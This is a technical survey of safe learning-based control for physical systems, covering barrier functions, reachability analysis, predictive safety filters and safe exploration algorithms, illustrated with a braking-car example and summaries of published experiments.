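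For the car, let $u$ run from 0 (coasting) to 1 (full braking). The distance $d$ then changes at the rate $-v$ and the speed $v$ at the rate $-bu$. If $h$ is the stopping margin $d - v^2/(2b)$, the condition becomes

$$u \ge 1 - \frac{ch}{v}.$$

With $c = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may coast if its margin is at least 20 metres. It must brake with at least half strength when the margin is 10 metres, and with full strength when the margin is zero.

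The distance $d$ alone would not work as a barrier function $h$. The pedal affects the distance only through the speed, so $\nabla h\cdot g$ would be zero. The condition would reduce to $v \le cd$, which holds or fails regardless of the pedal input.

### Subtracting the model error

In practice the engineer has only estimates $\hat f$ and $\hat g$, with limits on their errors: $\lVert f-\hat f\rVert \le \Delta_f$ and $\lVert g-\hat g\rVert \le \Delta_g$. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, build these limits into the condition. (They also learn $h$ from demonstrations, which a later section covers.) We first split the true rate of change of $h$ into a part the model predicts and a part it misses:

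$$\dot h = \nabla h\cdot(\hat f + \hat g u) + \nabla h\cdot\big[(f-\hat f) + (g-\hat g)u\big].$$

We don't know the second part, but the product of two vectors is never lower than minus the product of their lengths. The second part is therefore at least $-\lVert\nabla h\rVert(\Delta_f + \Delta_g\lVert u\rVert)$. Requiring the barrier condition to hold even in that worst case gives the robust condition:

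$$\nabla h\cdot(\hat f+\hat g u) \;-\; \lVert\nabla h\rVert\,\big(\Delta_f+\Delta_g\lVert u\rVert\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha(h).$$

An action that satisfies it satisfies the original condition for every $f$ and $g$ within the limits, including the true ones.

The gradient norm appears because a given error does more harm where $h$ is steep. The error in $f$, such as an unknown slope of the road, matters even when the car is coasting. The error in $g$, such as weaker brakes than the model predicts, is multiplied by the size of the action, so it matters only when the car brakes. Braking harder therefore increases both the predicted safety and the uncertainty. If $\lVert\nabla h\rVert\Delta_g$ is larger than the length of $\nabla h\cdot\hat g$, the uncertainty grows faster than the predicted safety, and any nonzero action makes the worst case worse.

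Suppose the model says $b = 8$ and the engineer claims it is wrong by at most a fraction $\rho$. Only the effect of braking on speed is uncertain, so we can multiply the error by the steepness of $h$ in the speed direction alone. With $h$ still based on $b = 8$, the car must brake at

$$u \ge \frac{1-ch/v}{1-\rho}.$$

At 20 m/s and 31 metres from the wall, the model's stopping margin is 6 metres. With $c = 1$, the permitted actions are:

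| Error bound $\rho$ | Permitted braking, as a share of full braking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% to 100% |
| 10% | 78% to 100% |
| 25% | 93% to 100% |
| 50% | None (140% would be needed) |

The row for 25% is misleading. If the true $b$ is 6, which a 25% bound allows, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop and has only 31. The filter still finds permitted actions, but they run out as the car gets closer. The guarantee requires a permitted action at every state in the safe set, and a barrier function designed for brakes of 8 m/s² doesn't ensure there is one.

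The engineer has to redesign $h$ for the weakest brakes the bound allows, $b_{\min} = (1-\rho)\times 8$. With $h = d - v^2/(2b_{\min})$, the worst-case requirement is again $u \ge 1 - ch/v$, and full braking meets it even on the boundary. A larger error bound makes the new safe set smaller.

The general formula would be too strict here because the full gradient norm also allows for error in the relation between speed and distance, although speed is by definition the rate at which distance changes. For $\rho = 25\%$ and a speed of 20 m/s, the formula requires 101.5% of full braking on the boundary, so it would reject a safe set.

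### Braking with a wrong bound and with a loose one

Suppose the true braking deceleration is 6 m/s² and the learner drives at 20 m/s until the redesigned margin reaches zero. The filter then brakes fully.

| Claimed error bound | Weakest braking assumed | Distance at which full braking starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Impact at 10 m/s |
| 10% | 7.2 m/s² | 27.8 m | Impact at about 8.2 m/s |
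| 25% | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | Stops at the wall |
| 50% | 4 m/s² | 50 m | No impact, but braking starts 16.7 m early |

The impact speed is $\sqrt{20^2 - 2\times 6\times d}$. A claimed error bound of 10% hardly helps, because the true error is 25% and the proof covers only systems within the bound. The filter also gives no warning, because its calculated margin stays positive until the car starts to brake, and by then the car cannot brake any harder.

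The 50% bound is safe but slows the car more than necessary. It lowers the highest permitted speed at any given distance by 18%. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 50 metres away takes 5 seconds to reach the wall, while one that keeps its speed and then brakes at 6 m/s² takes 4.2. The filter recovers some of this time by measuring the state again at each step. Because the real brakes are stronger than the filter assumes, the margin grows during braking, and the learner may then brake less hard.

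Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describe this as a dilemma for designers. Conservative bounds shrink the safe set and restrict the learner, while bounds that don't cover the true dynamics leave the real system without a guarantee. The second mistake is worse. In the example, it wrecks the car, whereas being too conservative loses less than a second.

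### Computing the safe set as a game

We derived the car's barrier function from a formula for stopping distance, but most machines have no such formula. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead computes the safe set by assuming that the unknown part of the dynamics always acts in the most dangerous way the error bound allows.

In the version Fisac and colleagues use, the controller chooses the control $u$ and the opponent chooses a disturbance $w$ from a set $\hat{\mathcal D}(x)$, which is the error bound at state $x$. A function $l(x)$ is non-negative wherever the constraints hold. For the car, $l$ can simply be the distance to the wall. The value of a state is the lowest $l$ that the system will ever reach if both sides play as well as they can:

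$$V(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\, l(x(t)).$$

The safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$.

In the car example, the opponent picks the weakest brakes the bound allows, and the controller's best response is to brake fully. The closest approach to the wall is then $d - v^2/(2b_{\min})$, where a negative value means the car needed that much more room. This is the redesigned barrier function from before, but now it follows from the braking limit and the error bound, with no need to guess $h$. This overlap makes the two methods worth studying together, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) does.

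To find $V$, a computer solves the equation

$$\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V(x),\;\max_u\min_w \nabla V(x)\cdot \dot x\,\Big\}=0,$$

usually on a grid of states and before the machine starts to operate. In each state, either the lowest point is now, so that $V = l$, or it is still to come and $V$ stays constant while both sides play optimally.

The resulting filter lets the learner take any action inside the safe set and imposes the computed safe action only on the boundary. As long as the true disturbance stays within its bound, the system never leaves the set.

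The grid is the main limitation. With 100 values per variable, it has 10,000 points for the car's two state variables and would have a trillion for six. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly with the number of dimensions. They point to ways of splitting a system into loosely connected parts, and they use a simple point-mass model in their experiment.

In that experiment, a small quadrotor learned to follow a vertical trajectory close to the ground. It started from an uninformative policy, improved it by reinforcement learning and never crashed. The researchers then turned on a fan, creating a disturbance the quadrotor had not met before. With a fixed error bound, the disturbance could make the quadrotor hit the ground, even though the safety policy was designed for the worst case. When a component checked the bound against new observations, the quadrotor retreated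 from the disturbed region. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, describes the framework as intervening when the safety guarantee requires it or when confidence in that guarantee falls.

### Always keeping a backup plan

A predictive filter doesn't need to know the whole safe set. It only needs to find one safe plan from the current state. At each step, the filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger looks for a sequence of $N$ actions whose first action is as close as possible to the learner's proposal. In the simplest version, which assumes a model that is exact in some known region, the plan must meet these conditions:

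1. It starts from the measured state and follows the model.
2. All its states and actions respect the constraints and stay in the region where the model is accurate.
3. It ends in a *terminal safe set*, from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

For the car, the terminal set could be the states in which it is standing still. If a plan exists, the machine carries out the plan's first action, and the filter plans again. If no new plan exists, the machine follows the rest of the last plan. When that plan ends, the machine is in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over as the fallback policy.

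The guarantee follows by induction. If the machine has a safe plan now, it will still have the rest of that plan after one step. So it always has a safe plan, provided only that it starts with one.

Suppose the car has a correct model and travels at 20 m/s, 35.5 metres from the wall. The learner proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. This would leave the car 33.5 metres away at 20.3 m/s, and from that speed it needs 34.3 metres to stop. No safe plan starts with this action, so the filter allows an acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s².

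A short planning horizon can make the filter conservative. Thirty steps of 0.1 seconds cover 3 seconds, in which the car can stop from at most 18 m/s. If every plan has to end at a standstill, the filter blocks higher speeds even on an empty road. A larger terminal set or a longer horizon removes the problem, but a longer horizon requires more computation at every step.

When the model is wrong, the real state drifts from the planned one. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the plan with a tube that widens with each predicted step and contains the real trajectory with a chosen probability. The planned states must stay far enough inside the constraints that the whole tube satisfies them.

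*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) derives an error bound for a linear model with two sources of error. The model error stays within a known set with probability $p_\theta$, and random noise, which may be unbounded, stays within a second set with probability $p_s$. A feedback controller steers the real state back towards the plan, so the combined deviation stays within a tube with probability at least $p_\theta p_s$ at every step. If both probabilities are 99%, this bound is about 98%.

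The linear method guarantees a probability of satisfying the constraints at each step separately, which is weaker than Wabersich and Zeilinger's definition of safety as a probability that all constraints hold at all steps. Because small risks at each step add up, an engineer who wants to limit failures per episode has to choose a much higher probability of satisfying the constraints at each step and accept a wider tube.

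### Filters around real learning algorithms

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, put a barrier filter around two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, which have no safety guarantees of their own. Their filter works in discrete time and requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

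so $h$ may lose at most a fraction $\eta$ of its value per step. It subtracts an allowance for model error, which the algorithm estimates from data between episodes. They prove that the safe set is forward invariant with probability $1-\delta$ if the true dynamics stay within the estimated error intervals with that probability and every state in the set has a permitted action.

A filter can make learning less efficient. If the learner proposes an action that would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the learner's next update still starts from the policy that proposed that action. Cheng and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and add its output to the learner's proposals. Updates then start from the behaviour the machine carried out. By the end of training on a simulated pendulum, the filter no longer had to intervene.

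| Experiment | Error in the filter's model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a simulated pendulum (Cheng and colleagues) | Mass and length both 40% too high | Severe violations during learning | Never left the safe region |
| Fourth of five cars in simulated traffic (Cheng and colleagues) | No drag, inaccurate model of neighbouring drivers | Collisions in almost all trials | No violations |
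| Simulated car on a narrow road (Wabersich and colleagues) | Linear model fitted to 30 seconds of driving | Often left the road | No violations in 30 episodes |

In the traffic test, the filter enforced a 2-metre gap while the learner was optimising for fuel savings. The unfiltered learners still collided late in training. DDPG failed to find a good policy even with the filter, but it stayed safe throughout, which supports the claim that safety doesn't depend on the learner's success. TRPO learned faster with the filter than without it.

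The pendulum experiment doesn't test the guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the state. The effect of a torque is inversely proportional to the mass times the square of the length, so the real torque was 2.7 times as effective as the model predicted, and this error depends on the action. It is still encouraging that the filter tolerated this particular error.

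The learner adjusted the car's steering and acceleration policy over repeated attempts to follow a narrow, winding road, where it had to stay within 1 metre of the centre line. To leave room for the tube, the filter kept its plans within 0.87 metres and limited planned braking to about 5 m/s², although the car could reach 6. Over 100 repetitions, the filtered learner converged slightly more slowly and ended with slightly worse performance on average. By the $3/n$ rule, thirty independent episodes without a violation would bound the violation rate only at about 10%, and these episodes weren't independent because each policy was based on earlier results.

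Taylor and colleagues tested a barrier filter that made no allowance for model error. They changed the mass and electrical parameters of a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, by up to 15% without updating the filter's model, and the vehicle left the safe set. On a real Segway, the filter's model was also inaccurate enough that the vehicle exceeded its limit on tipping speed. After they trained the filter on data from several runs, the simulated vehicle stayed within its safe set and the real one did better.

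### When the bound is wrong

The error bound is the hardest assumption for an engineer to verify. For some models, no finite bound can hold everywhere. If a linear model has a slightly wrong coefficient, its error grows in proportion to the state, so it exceeds any fixed bound when the state is large enough. Wabersich and colleagues therefore calculate the bound over a large region and assume that the error doesn't exceed it elsewhere.

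Fisac and colleagues reply that a filter can watch its own premise. They prove that if the true disturbance is inside the bound by a margin $m$, the bound will remain valid for at least

$$\Delta t = \frac{m}{(L_w+L_{\hat{\mathcal D}})\,C},$$

where $L_w$ and $L_{\hat{\mathcal D}}$ limit how quickly the disturbance and the bound change from state to state, and $C$ limits how fast the state itself changes. Suppose the margin is 0.5 m/s², both $L$ values are 0.1 and $C$ is 20. The bound is then certain to hold for another 0.125 seconds, which is enough for one more control step but not for stopping. If the road suddenly becomes icy, the premise that the disturbance changes gradually fails as well.

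### When the state is only estimated

The calculations so far use the exact state. If the car travels at 20 m/s but its sensor reads 19, the filter underestimates the stopping distance by 3.2 metres, even if it models the brakes correctly. Because the distance is proportional to the square of the speed, a 5% error in speed causes an error of about 10% in distance.

Lindemann and colleagues' filter also subtracts $C_u\Delta_X$ to account for error in the estimated state. Here $\Delta_X$ is a bound on that error, and $C_u$ is a bound on how much the left side of the robust condition, with $\alpha(h)$ added, changes per unit of error. Their method can use camera images if each image determines the state and the estimate's error has a known bound, but neither holds when the sun blinds the camera.

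### When the brakes aren't strong enough

Taylor and colleagues define their barrier condition for controls of any size, so a car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres from a wall, counts as safe because braking at 10 m/s² would stop it in time. The filter would command 10 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 6. A barrier function certifies safety for a real machine only if, at every state in the safe set, some action within the machine's limits satisfies the condition.

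Cheng and colleagues include the limits and add a slack variable for when no action qualifies. The filter may then violate the condition by an amount $\epsilon$, at a very high penalty. If a slack of $\epsilon$ is also enough in the surrounding states, the system stays in the larger set where $h \ge -\epsilon/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a slack of 0.5 metres, the car's margin could fall to $-5$ metres, which means a crash. Slack therefore helps only if there is spare room beyond the boundary. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid safe set and that computing one is difficult.

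Predictive filters have a similar problem when the system reaches a state from which the planner has no feasible plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This can help a car that has drifted slightly over a lane marking, but not one that no longer has room to stop.

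Reachability analysis accounts for actuator limits from the start, but it is hard to scale to systems with many state variables. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 by Bansal and co-authors that uses neural networks and predictive control to make it scalable. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* cites a 2024 paper on training neural barrier functions for systems with limited inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) studies predictive filters whose dynamics model is a neural network.

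A neural network that approximates $V$ avoids the trillion grid points but introduces its own error. If it overestimates the car's margin by 3 metres, the car brakes 3 metres too late, just as it would with a wrong model of the brakes. The certificate therefore needs a bound on the network's error as well as the bound on the dynamics.

### When the control loop is too slow

The continuous-time barrier condition must hold at every instant, but a computer checks it only at intervals. Suppose the car has a margin of 1 metre at 20 m/s and the engineer has chosen $c = 20$ per second to make the filter less intrusive. The condition then permits coasting. If the next check comes 0.1 seconds later, the car has coasted 2 metres and its margin is $-1$ metre. The discrete-time condition of Cheng and colleagues rules this out, because $h$ can't fall by more than its current value in one step. In continuous-time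 terms, $c$ multiplied by the time between checks must not exceed 1.

The brakes also take time to respond. In the simulated car of Wabersich and colleagues, the actual acceleration lags the requested acceleration by 0.3 seconds. At 20 m/s, this adds nearly 6 metres to the stopping distance, more than the 5.6 metres that raising the error bound from 10% to 25% added to the safe distance. Their filter can account for the lag because its model includes the current acceleration as a state variable. If a filter's model contains only distance and speed, the error bound has to cover the lag as model error.

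## Learning the dynamics while staying safe

The filter with a 50% error bound kept the car out of the wall but made it brake 16.7 metres early. A few hard stops would have shown that the brakes were better than the worst case. An agent can therefore start with a wide error bound and a small safe set, collect data where it would stay safe even under the worst plausible dynamics, and use the data to tighten the bound and enlarge the set.

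To do this, the agent needs a model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. Most of the theory uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* $k(z,z')$ sets how correlated the function's values are at two inputs, usually strongly for nearby inputs and weakly for distant ones. Given measurements, the process gives a predicted value $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for every input $z$. The agent treats every function that stays within $\mu(z)\pm\beta\sigma(z)$ as plausible, where $\beta$ sets the width of the interval.

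### One full cycle

Suppose the car has to brake from a line 20 metres before the wall, and the unknown function is its deceleration under full braking at each speed. The engineer's prior guess is $m = 7$ m/s² with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0 = 2$, and $\beta = 2$. After one exact measurement $y$ at speed $z_1$, the Gaussian process gives

$$\mu(z)=m+\rho\,(y-m),\qquad \sigma(z)=\sigma_0\sqrt{1-\rho^2},\qquad \rho=e^{-(z-z_1)^2/(2\ell^2)}.$$

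The *length scale* $\ell$ sets how far a measurement carries, here 20 m/s. The true deceleration is about 6 m/s² at every speed.

1. The agent computes the worst case. Before any data, the plausible range is 3 to 11 m/s². At 3 m/s² the car can stop within 20 metres from 11 m/s, so speeds up to 11 m/s are safe.
2. It picks an informative test inside the safe set, braking from 10 m/s.
3. It measures a deceleration of 6 m/s² at 10 m/s and at the lower speeds it passes through.
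4. It updates the model. Using only the measurement at 10 m/s, the range at 14 m/s is now 5.2 to 6.8 m/s².
5. It recomputes the safe set. At 5.2 m/s² the car stops from 14 m/s in about 19 metres, so 14 m/s is now safe.

A second cycle, with a test at 14 m/s, shows that 15 m/s is also safe. The true limit is 15.5 m/s, and the agent approaches it without crossing it. This depends on the plausible range containing the true deceleration at every speed the agent considers in every cycle.

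### Lyapunov functions

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply this cycle to whole policies. They count a policy as safe in a region if the region is forward invariant (the system never leaves it) and the system eventually reaches a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. This region is the policy's *region of attraction*.

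They find such a region using a *Lyapunov function* $v(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For mechanical systems, energy is often a good candidate. If every step under the policy $\pi$ lowers $v$ throughout the set where $v(x)\le c$, the state can't leave that set and moves towards the target. A barrier condition, by contrast, lets the system drift towards the boundary at a limited rate.

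The agent doesn't know the true next state, but it can bound the value of $v$ there. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, then $v$ at the true next state is at most $v(\mu)+L_v\beta\sigma$. A computer can check only finitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues put a grid over the state space, with every state within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. They prove that the set $v(x)\le c$ is a region of attraction, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if every grid point in it satisfies

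$$v(\mu(x,\pi(x)))+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,\pi(x)) \;<\; v(x)-L_\Delta\tau,\qquad L_\Delta=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v.$$

The term $L_\Delta\tau$ accounts for the states between grid points. Moving the state by $\tau$ changes $v(x)$ by at most $L_v\tau$. It also changes the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so the next state moves by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. With $L_v=1$, $L_f=1.1$, $L_\pi=2$ and $\tau=0.01$, $v$ has to fall by more than 0.043 at each grid point. Very close to the target, $v$ is too small to fall by that much, so the argument there has to rely on the initial policy.

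Each round of the idealised algorithm has four steps:

- Find the policy with the largest certified set, which means the largest $c$.
- List the state-action pairs whose worst-case next state is still inside that set. An exploratory action may raise $v$, because the policy can bring the system back afterwards.
- Drive the system to the pair with the greatest uncertainty and take a measurement there.
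- Update the Gaussian process.

The full theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ across all rounds together, every certified set lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system outside it. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also explored at least as much as an ideal explorer that starts from the same safe set and knows the value of $v$ after each safe action to within $\epsilon$.

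This last result assumes that the agent can reach any state in the certified set whenever it needs a measurement there. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that this amounts to having a simulator that can start from any state, which ordinary online learning doesn't provide.

### The pendulum experiment and its premises

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to bring it back once it tilts past a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the policy designed with it was stable only in a small region. The agent then trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the region certified as stable was much larger and still lay inside the true stable region. The new policy controlled the pendulum far better, and the pendulum never fell during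 learning.

The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics, a fully observed state, a known Lyapunov function and measurement noise of known size. It also has three premises about what the engineer knows:

- **A policy that already stabilises the system near the target.** This is often realistic, because a rough model is usually accurate near the target.
- **Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the policy and the Lyapunov function.** An engineer can compute the last two and may be able to derive the first from physics.
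- **A bound on the complexity of the unknown part of the dynamics.** This bound determines $\beta$, and it is the hardest premise to justify.

Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta=2$ in the experiment instead of using the theorem's value, because they found the theoretical intervals too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledge that this gives a high-probability condition for each state separately, but not for all states at once. The good result is therefore evidence about $\beta=2$ on this pendulum and doesn't test the theorem.

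### The bound that data cannot supply

The measure of complexity is the norm of a function in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), the space of functions that a kernel can build. A simple member is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(z_i,z)$, and its squared norm is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)$. Functions that change quickly have large norms, since

$$|f(z)-f(z')|\;\le\;\lVert f\rVert_k\sqrt{k(z,z)+k(z',z')-2k(z,z')}.$$

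If $B$ is an upper limit on this norm, a valid width after $t$ measurements is

$$\beta_t = B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\det\big(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\big)\Big)},$$

where $R$ limits the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the model, and $K_t$ contains the kernel values between the measured inputs. The agent can compute the second term from the measured inputs and the assumed noise level, but $B$ has to come from somewhere else.

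In the car example the measurements are exact, so the second term is zero and $\beta=2$ is valid for norms up to 2. Suppose the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s² when it is moving faster than 12 m/s. The test at 10 m/s gives the same result as before, so the agent then tests 14 m/s and hits the wall at about 3 m/s. If the deceleration drops from 6 to 3 m/s² over an interval of 0.2 m/s, then by the inequality above, the norm of the deviation from the prior guess is at least 150.

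More data at the tested speeds wouldn't have helped. Any finite set of measurements is compatible with a sharp drop between or beyond the measured points, so the data give a lower bound on the norm but no upper bound. The two-environments argument applies here too, with smoothness as the missing knowledge.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. They consider it mostly harmless to assume that the function belongs to a sufficiently rich space of this kind, but they object to assuming a known bound on its norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, repeat the argument for control engineers and conclude that algorithms that depend on such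 a bound can't currently be made safe in practice.

### What a guessed width does

Fiedler and colleagues study SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that tunes a controller's settings instead of learning the system's dynamics. It uses the same kind of confidence interval, and it is allowed to try only settings whose performance is above a safety threshold. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the interval's theoretical width with a heuristic, such as a constant $\beta$ of 2, 3 or 4.

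They first checked the intervals by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drawing 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each. With $\beta=2$, the true function left the interval at one or more points in 27% of cases on average, but this rate varied greatly between functions.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions. Where the algorithm computed its width from a norm bound, the target probability of any violation was 1%. The last row is for LoSBO, a fix they propose.

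| Width of the interval | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Computed with $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed with $B=10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Computed with $B=20$ (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

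With $B=2.5$, the violation rate is below the 1% target on average, but more than 13 times the target on the worst function. Looking only at the average could mislead a researcher about the bound, because the engineer has one machine and the guarantee has to hold for that machine's function.

A very cautious guess isn't a good solution either, because when $B$ was twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs couldn't explore at all. Even with the correct norm, three in ten couldn't. The algorithm also needs the right kernel. In a separate test with the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, safety violations occurred again.

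Researchers have used the heuristics successfully on real robots, as Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge. If a failed trial does little harm, an engineer can adjust $\beta$ until failures become rare, but safe exploration is supposed to prevent the failures that happen during that adjustment. Fiedler and colleagues' experiments used artificial functions of one variable, so the percentages don't carry over to learned dynamics. The same problem still arises there, since Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum experiment also used $\beta=2$.

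### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to compute the width from the formula for $\beta_t$ above. Fiedler and colleagues call this version Real-β-SafeOpt, and the table rows with a stated $B$ use it. It removes the arbitrary constant but still needs $B$.

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) drops the norm from the safety rule. After a measurement $y$ at setting $x$, it accepts a new setting $x'$ if

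$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h,$$

where $E$ limits the noise, $L$ is a Lipschitz constant and $h$ is the safety threshold. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every accepted setting is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process only chooses which accepted setting to try next, so $\beta$ no longer affects safety and the engineer can tune it freely.

In the car example, the setting is the speed $v$ at which the car starts to brake, and the performance is the distance left to the wall when it stops. The true performance is $20-v^2/12$ metres. If 8 m/s is known to be safe, the measurements are exact and $L=3$ metres per m/s, successive tests extend the safe speed to 12.9, 14.9 and 15.4 m/s. If the engineer wrongly uses $L=1.5$, the first extension is to 17.8 m/s, and the car hits the wall at that setting.

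So LoSBO replaces one piece of prior knowledge with another. The advantage is that engineers can interpret a limit on slope and may be able to derive it from physics or a good simulator. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%, so the proof already guaranteed zero violations, and the results don't show how safe guessed values of $L$ would be. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting, though it explored well in the tests. Their variant LoS-GP-UCB applies the same safety rule without a grid, so it can handle more settings at once.

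Other researchers try to estimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data and treats it as a local quantity, so that the algorithm can explore faster where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety theorem for the resulting algorithm. Since data alone can't exclude a sharp drop, a theorem like this needs a further assumption about which functions can occur, and an engineer would have to check that assumption.

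### ActSafe

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, keeps a set $\mathcal M_n$ of plausible dynamics and uses it in two opposite ways. It is pessimistic about safety, because it accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays within the budget $d$ under the worst dynamics in the set. It is optimistic about information. Among the accepted policies, it picks the one that could visit the most uncertain states under the most favourable dynamics in the set. In simplified form, it solves

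$$\max_{\pi}\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{f'\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f')\le d,$$

where $J_c$ is expected total cost. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops seeking information and maximises the task reward.

If $\mathcal M_n$ contains the true dynamics, the true expected cost can't exceed the worst-case cost, which is within the budget. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They assume Gaussian noise, continuous policies, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, at least one policy already known to be safe, and again a known bound on the RKHS norm. The guarantee concerns expected cost, so the cost incurred in a single episode may still exceed the budget.

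ActSafe also provably finds, eventually, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it can safely reach. But the bound on the number of episodes this takes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound therefore gives little idea of how long learning takes in practice.

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian process models, running ten exploration episodes on a simulated pendulum and ten on a cart-pole. ActSafe incurred no safety costs. A version that planned with the average prediction was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety constraint. Pessimism kept ActSafe safe but also lowered the reward it reached.

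#### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

Gaussian processes scale poorly to camera images, so As and colleagues also built a version that uses an *ensemble*, several neural networks trained on the same task. This version keeps the structure of the idealised algorithm but not its assumptions.

| | Idealised algorithm | Neural version |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible dynamics | All functions within the confidence intervals | The members of the ensemble |
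| Worst case | Maximum over all plausible dynamics | Predicted cost plus a penalty for disagreement between members |
| Degree of pessimism | Follows from the norm bound | The researchers set it by hand |
| Starting knowledge | Policies known to be safe | 200,000 steps of data, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour |
| Safety result | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | Fewer violations in simulation |

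The first row matters most. A finite ensemble contains the true dynamics only if one of its members is exactly right, and the safety proof doesn't apply otherwise. The penalty for disagreement among members also misses any mistake they all share.

The main tests used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must avoid hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. Training ran for 5 million steps in total, including a 200-episode warm-up. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the budget far less than three earlier algorithms, though it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm. In three harder tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe exceeded the budget only once and earned far more reward than a version of ActSafe that didn't seek information.

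In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then moved to a second with different motor gearing and floor damping. Without ActSafe's pessimism and constraint-enforcing optimiser, the transfer wasn't always safe. These results support using pessimism, but they don't give the probability of failure on a new machine. The unpenalised warm-up would also be a problem on a real car. SOOPER, a later algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, instead falls back on a known conservative policy.

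### Conformal error bounds

*Conformal prediction* sets the interval's width from the model's past errors and needs no norm bound. Suppose we have $K$ past errors and want to bound the next one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the old and new errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$. So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, it is at most the $r$-th smallest past error, where $r=\lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. For $\alpha=2\%$ this requires at least 49 past errors, and with exactly 49 the bound is the largest of them.

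*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a barrier filter. Its method, SafeCARL, learns a correction to a rough model in the form $\tilde f(x)+\tilde g(x)u$, so the learned part can depend on the action, which the theorem of Cheng and colleagues didn't allow. Because the correction is linear in $u$, the filter's optimisation problem stays easy to solve. On a cart-pole, solving it took 0.38 milliseconds, compared with 2.51 for a model without this structure.

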